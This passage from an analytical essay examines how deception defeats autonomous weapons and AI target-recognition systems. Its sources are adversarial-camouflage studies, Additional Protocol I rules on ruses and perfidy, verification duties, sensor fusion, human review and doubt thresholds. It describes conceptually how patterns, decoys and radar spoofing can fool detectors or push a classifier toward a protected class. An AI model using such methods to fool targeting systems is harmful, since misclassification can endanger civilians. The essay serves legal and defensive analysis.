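Woo and Lee's outdoor results come from the 2021 experiment, so they are not a second confirmation. Other recent studies try to make the patterns less conspicuous or test them on other targets. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration that includes the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a method of editing vehicles in photographs to match their surroundings. The researchers report that the method lowered a measure of detection accuracy by more than 38%, also worked against detectors it was not designed for, and showed "promising" transfer to the physical world.

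*VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterns meant to hide people from drones. Its physical trials tested the patterns against five detectors and measured the share of video frames in which the detector missed the wearer. The study reports that the patterns remained effective as the wearer's pose and distance changed. If software used such a detector to count civilians, failing to detect some of them would lower the harm estimate and make an attack more likely. The same failure would make an attack on fighters trying to hide less likely.

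Claims of real-world success need scrutiny. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports real-world tests, but they used 1:24 scale model cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tests patterns closer to ordinary military camouflage, but only in digital images, and explicitly does not claim that they would hide anyone outdoors.

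These studies show that the weakness exists, but their percentages do not predict how often a weapon would fail. Most test ways of hiding an object, which makes a weapon more likely to hold fire. None tests whether a false image can get an attack past a harm ceiling.

### Ruses and perfidy

The law allows much of this deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. Ukraine's wooden launchers and Yugoslavia's log guns are ruses, as are tyres on a bomber if they are meant to confuse the enemy's software.

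The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the adversary to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intent to betray that belief. A fighter commits perfidy if he pretends to surrender and then shoots the people who come to capture him, or if he dresses as a civilian to get close enough to kill.

A launcher disguised as a civilian lorry is harder to classify. If its crew only want to avoid being seen, the disguise resembles camouflage. But it is perfidy if they use the disguise to approach enemy troops, who hold fire because they see a civilian vehicle, and then attack them. Painting a red cross on the lorry would be unlawful in either case, because Article 38 prohibits improper use of the emblem even when nobody is hurt.

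The patterns Woo and Lee tested against detection software make it less confident that any vehicle is present, which is close to ordinary camouflage. A pattern could instead make software classify an armoured vehicle as an ambulance, although a person looking at the same image would see an armoured vehicle. Article 37 refers to the confidence of an "adversary", and lawyers would have to decide whether a classification that no person saw can count as an adversary's confidence.

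A lawful ruse can still endanger civilians. A dummy launcher is a permitted decoy, but placing it beside an apartment block could draw a missile toward the residents. That is hard to reconcile with the defenders' duty, also set out in the Protocol, to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations.

### The attacker's duty to verify

An attacker must still verify that a target is military when the enemy uses deception. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the person or object about to be struck is the one the information concerns.

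Different deceptions cause errors in different parts of targeting. An attacker fooled by a wooden launcher is right that launchers are military objectives but wrong to trust the image. After a SIM card swap, all the attacker's information about a commander may be accurate, except that someone else is now carrying his phone.

Sari argues that the duty applies to the specific target, so an operator cannot fulfil it when activating a weapon that will choose its own targets later. The ICRC wants people to complete the assessment before activation. Deception complicates both approaches. An operator following the ICRC's approach must foresee disguises the enemy may not have invented yet. Under Sari's approach, the weapon must be able to detect them or return the decision to someone who can.

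The Israeli Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, shows how narrow a weapon's own check can be. According to its manufacturer, it searches an area for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library and dives onto a match. Sari points out that the hostile emission defines the target category, so the drone doesn't have to judge separately what the object is. That makes recognition simpler than identifying a tank from a picture, but it also means that a transmitter imitating a listed radar closely enough could draw the attack.

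Sari uses another Israeli weapon, the SPICE-250 bomb, to examine systems that recognize targets by their appearance. Such a system relies on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two match. An opponent can weaken that match with paint, plywood or tyres.

States also differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. In Sari's survey, Britain gives a target the benefit of "substantial" doubt, Norway requires that it is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief, which rules out mere speculation. Under an ICRC commentary, planners should seek more information even if the doubt is slight. Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because how certain an attacker must be depends on the military advantage and the risk posed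 by a mistake. But a weapon needs a rule for when to fire, so somebody has to turn that judgment into a setting.

### Several independent sensors

Denmark's military manual calls for several types of information, preferably independent of one another. Suppose a weapon has a camera and a radar. A tank has a disguise that fools the camera, so the camera recognizes it only 20% of the time, but the radar still recognizes it 90% of the time. A decoy looks like a tank to the camera 80% of the time and to the radar 10% of the time. If the sensors' errors are independent, the results depend on how the weapon combines them:

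| Rule for attacking | Attacks the disguised tank | Attacks the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports a tank | 92% | 82% |
| Both sensors report a tank | 18% | 8% |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates attacks on decoys, but an opponent can then usually protect a real tank by fooling only one sensor. It may be better to treat disagreement as a reason to look again. In this example the sensors disagree 74% of the time for both the tank and the decoy, so disagreement exposes most of the deceptions but doesn't show whether the target is a disguised tank or a decoy.

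Two sources may also not be independent. Israel's Gospel system, which Sari calls by its Hebrew name Habsora, reportedly checks whether a phone with a flagged number is at a given address. If the phone has changed hands, the check can confirm that it is in the house but not who is holding it.

### Checks for implausible patterns

A decoy may look right at any moment but behave wrongly over time. A launcher that never moves, has no crew and leaves no tracks deserves suspicion. For aerial video, Woo and Lee suggest looking for unusual patterns on vehicle surfaces and for objects whose detection changes oddly between frames. They did not test these defences. They also cite a benchmark study that found that locating a patch accurately does not always restore the detector's performance.

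An opponent can adapt to these checks by moving the decoy at night or adding a heat source. Ordinary behavior can also look implausible, as when a family's shared phone produces odd records or a farmer covers a tractor with whatever is available.

If the system treats an anomaly as a sign of hostile deception, it endangers civilians who behave unusually. But if it calls off the attack whenever it detects an anomaly, an opponent can protect a real launcher by making it look fake. The system should therefore collect more information rather than decide whether to attack based on the anomaly alone.

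### Human review

People can easily spot some deceptions that defeat software, such as a brightly patterned roof on a car. But a reviewer who sees only the software's proposed targets won't see the car it missed or the civilians it failed to count. Reviewers would need to examine some of the original images, including places where the software reported nothing.

Human reviewers are less useful against decoys made to fool people. The log guns in Kosovo deceived pilots and analysts, and the wooden launchers apparently deceived Russian drone crews. Fang and colleagues designed their camouflage to look natural to people, so a reviewer might also miss what the software missed.

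A reviewer can check only what the available time allows. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each name could not have established who would be carrying that person's phone at night. Sari argues that the law requires human verification when it is feasible and more reliable than the machine, other things being equal, but not when the delay would eliminate nearly all of the attacker's military advantage. That exception applies more clearly to intercepting an incoming missile than to attacking a man asleep at home.

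### Holding fire under doubt

The Protocol requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt, and it has a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Sari thinks a weapon can apply these presumptions by withholding fire whenever its confidence in a match is below a set level that a reasonable commander would accept. He also considers a weapon that disengages whenever it detects any risk to civilians. Such a weapon would not need to judge proportionality, but it would be much less useful.

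An opponent can exploit either default by creating doubt. The Harpy reportedly calls off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, so a radar crew can save itself by switching the radar off. The attacker may still benefit, because a silent radar cannot guide missiles. But a launcher disguised as a lorry can wait safely and fire later.

Suppose 100 covered lorries use a road, and 40 of them conceal launchers. They all look alike, so each has a 40% chance of being a military target. A weapon that requires 90% certainty attacks none of them, which spares 60 civilian lorries and 40 launchers. Lowering the requirement to 40% would not make the weapon any better at telling the lorries apart, but it would allow attacks on all 100, including the 60 civilian lorries whose drivers had no part in the disguise.

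More information can separate launchers from civilian lorries. If several hours of surveillance correctly flag 80% of the launchers and wrongly flag 5% of the lorries, the attacker has 35 suspects, of which 32 are launchers. That is about 91%, enough to meet the original requirement, although the other three are civilian lorries. The same surveillance helps much less when launchers are rare. With four launchers among 60 civilian lorries, only about half the flagged vehicles would be launchers, and the weapon should keep holding fire.

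Uncertainty about the civilian count creates the same incentive. Suppose a weapon adds a safety margin to its estimate before comparing it with a ceiling of five. If the central estimate is two and the margin is two, the attack can go ahead. An opponent who disrupts the attacker's surveillance could widen the margin to four and stop the attack without moving any civilians closer. Removing the margin would remove that incentive, but it would also put civilians at greater risk whenever smoke, bad weather or a power cut made the estimate unreliable.

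The ban on perfidy is meant to keep this kind of restraint possible, because soldiers who have been shot at from a fake ambulance have a reason to distrust the next real one. Punishing people who misuse protected status discourages the deception, while requiring less certainty before an attack shifts the risk to everyone who looks like them.
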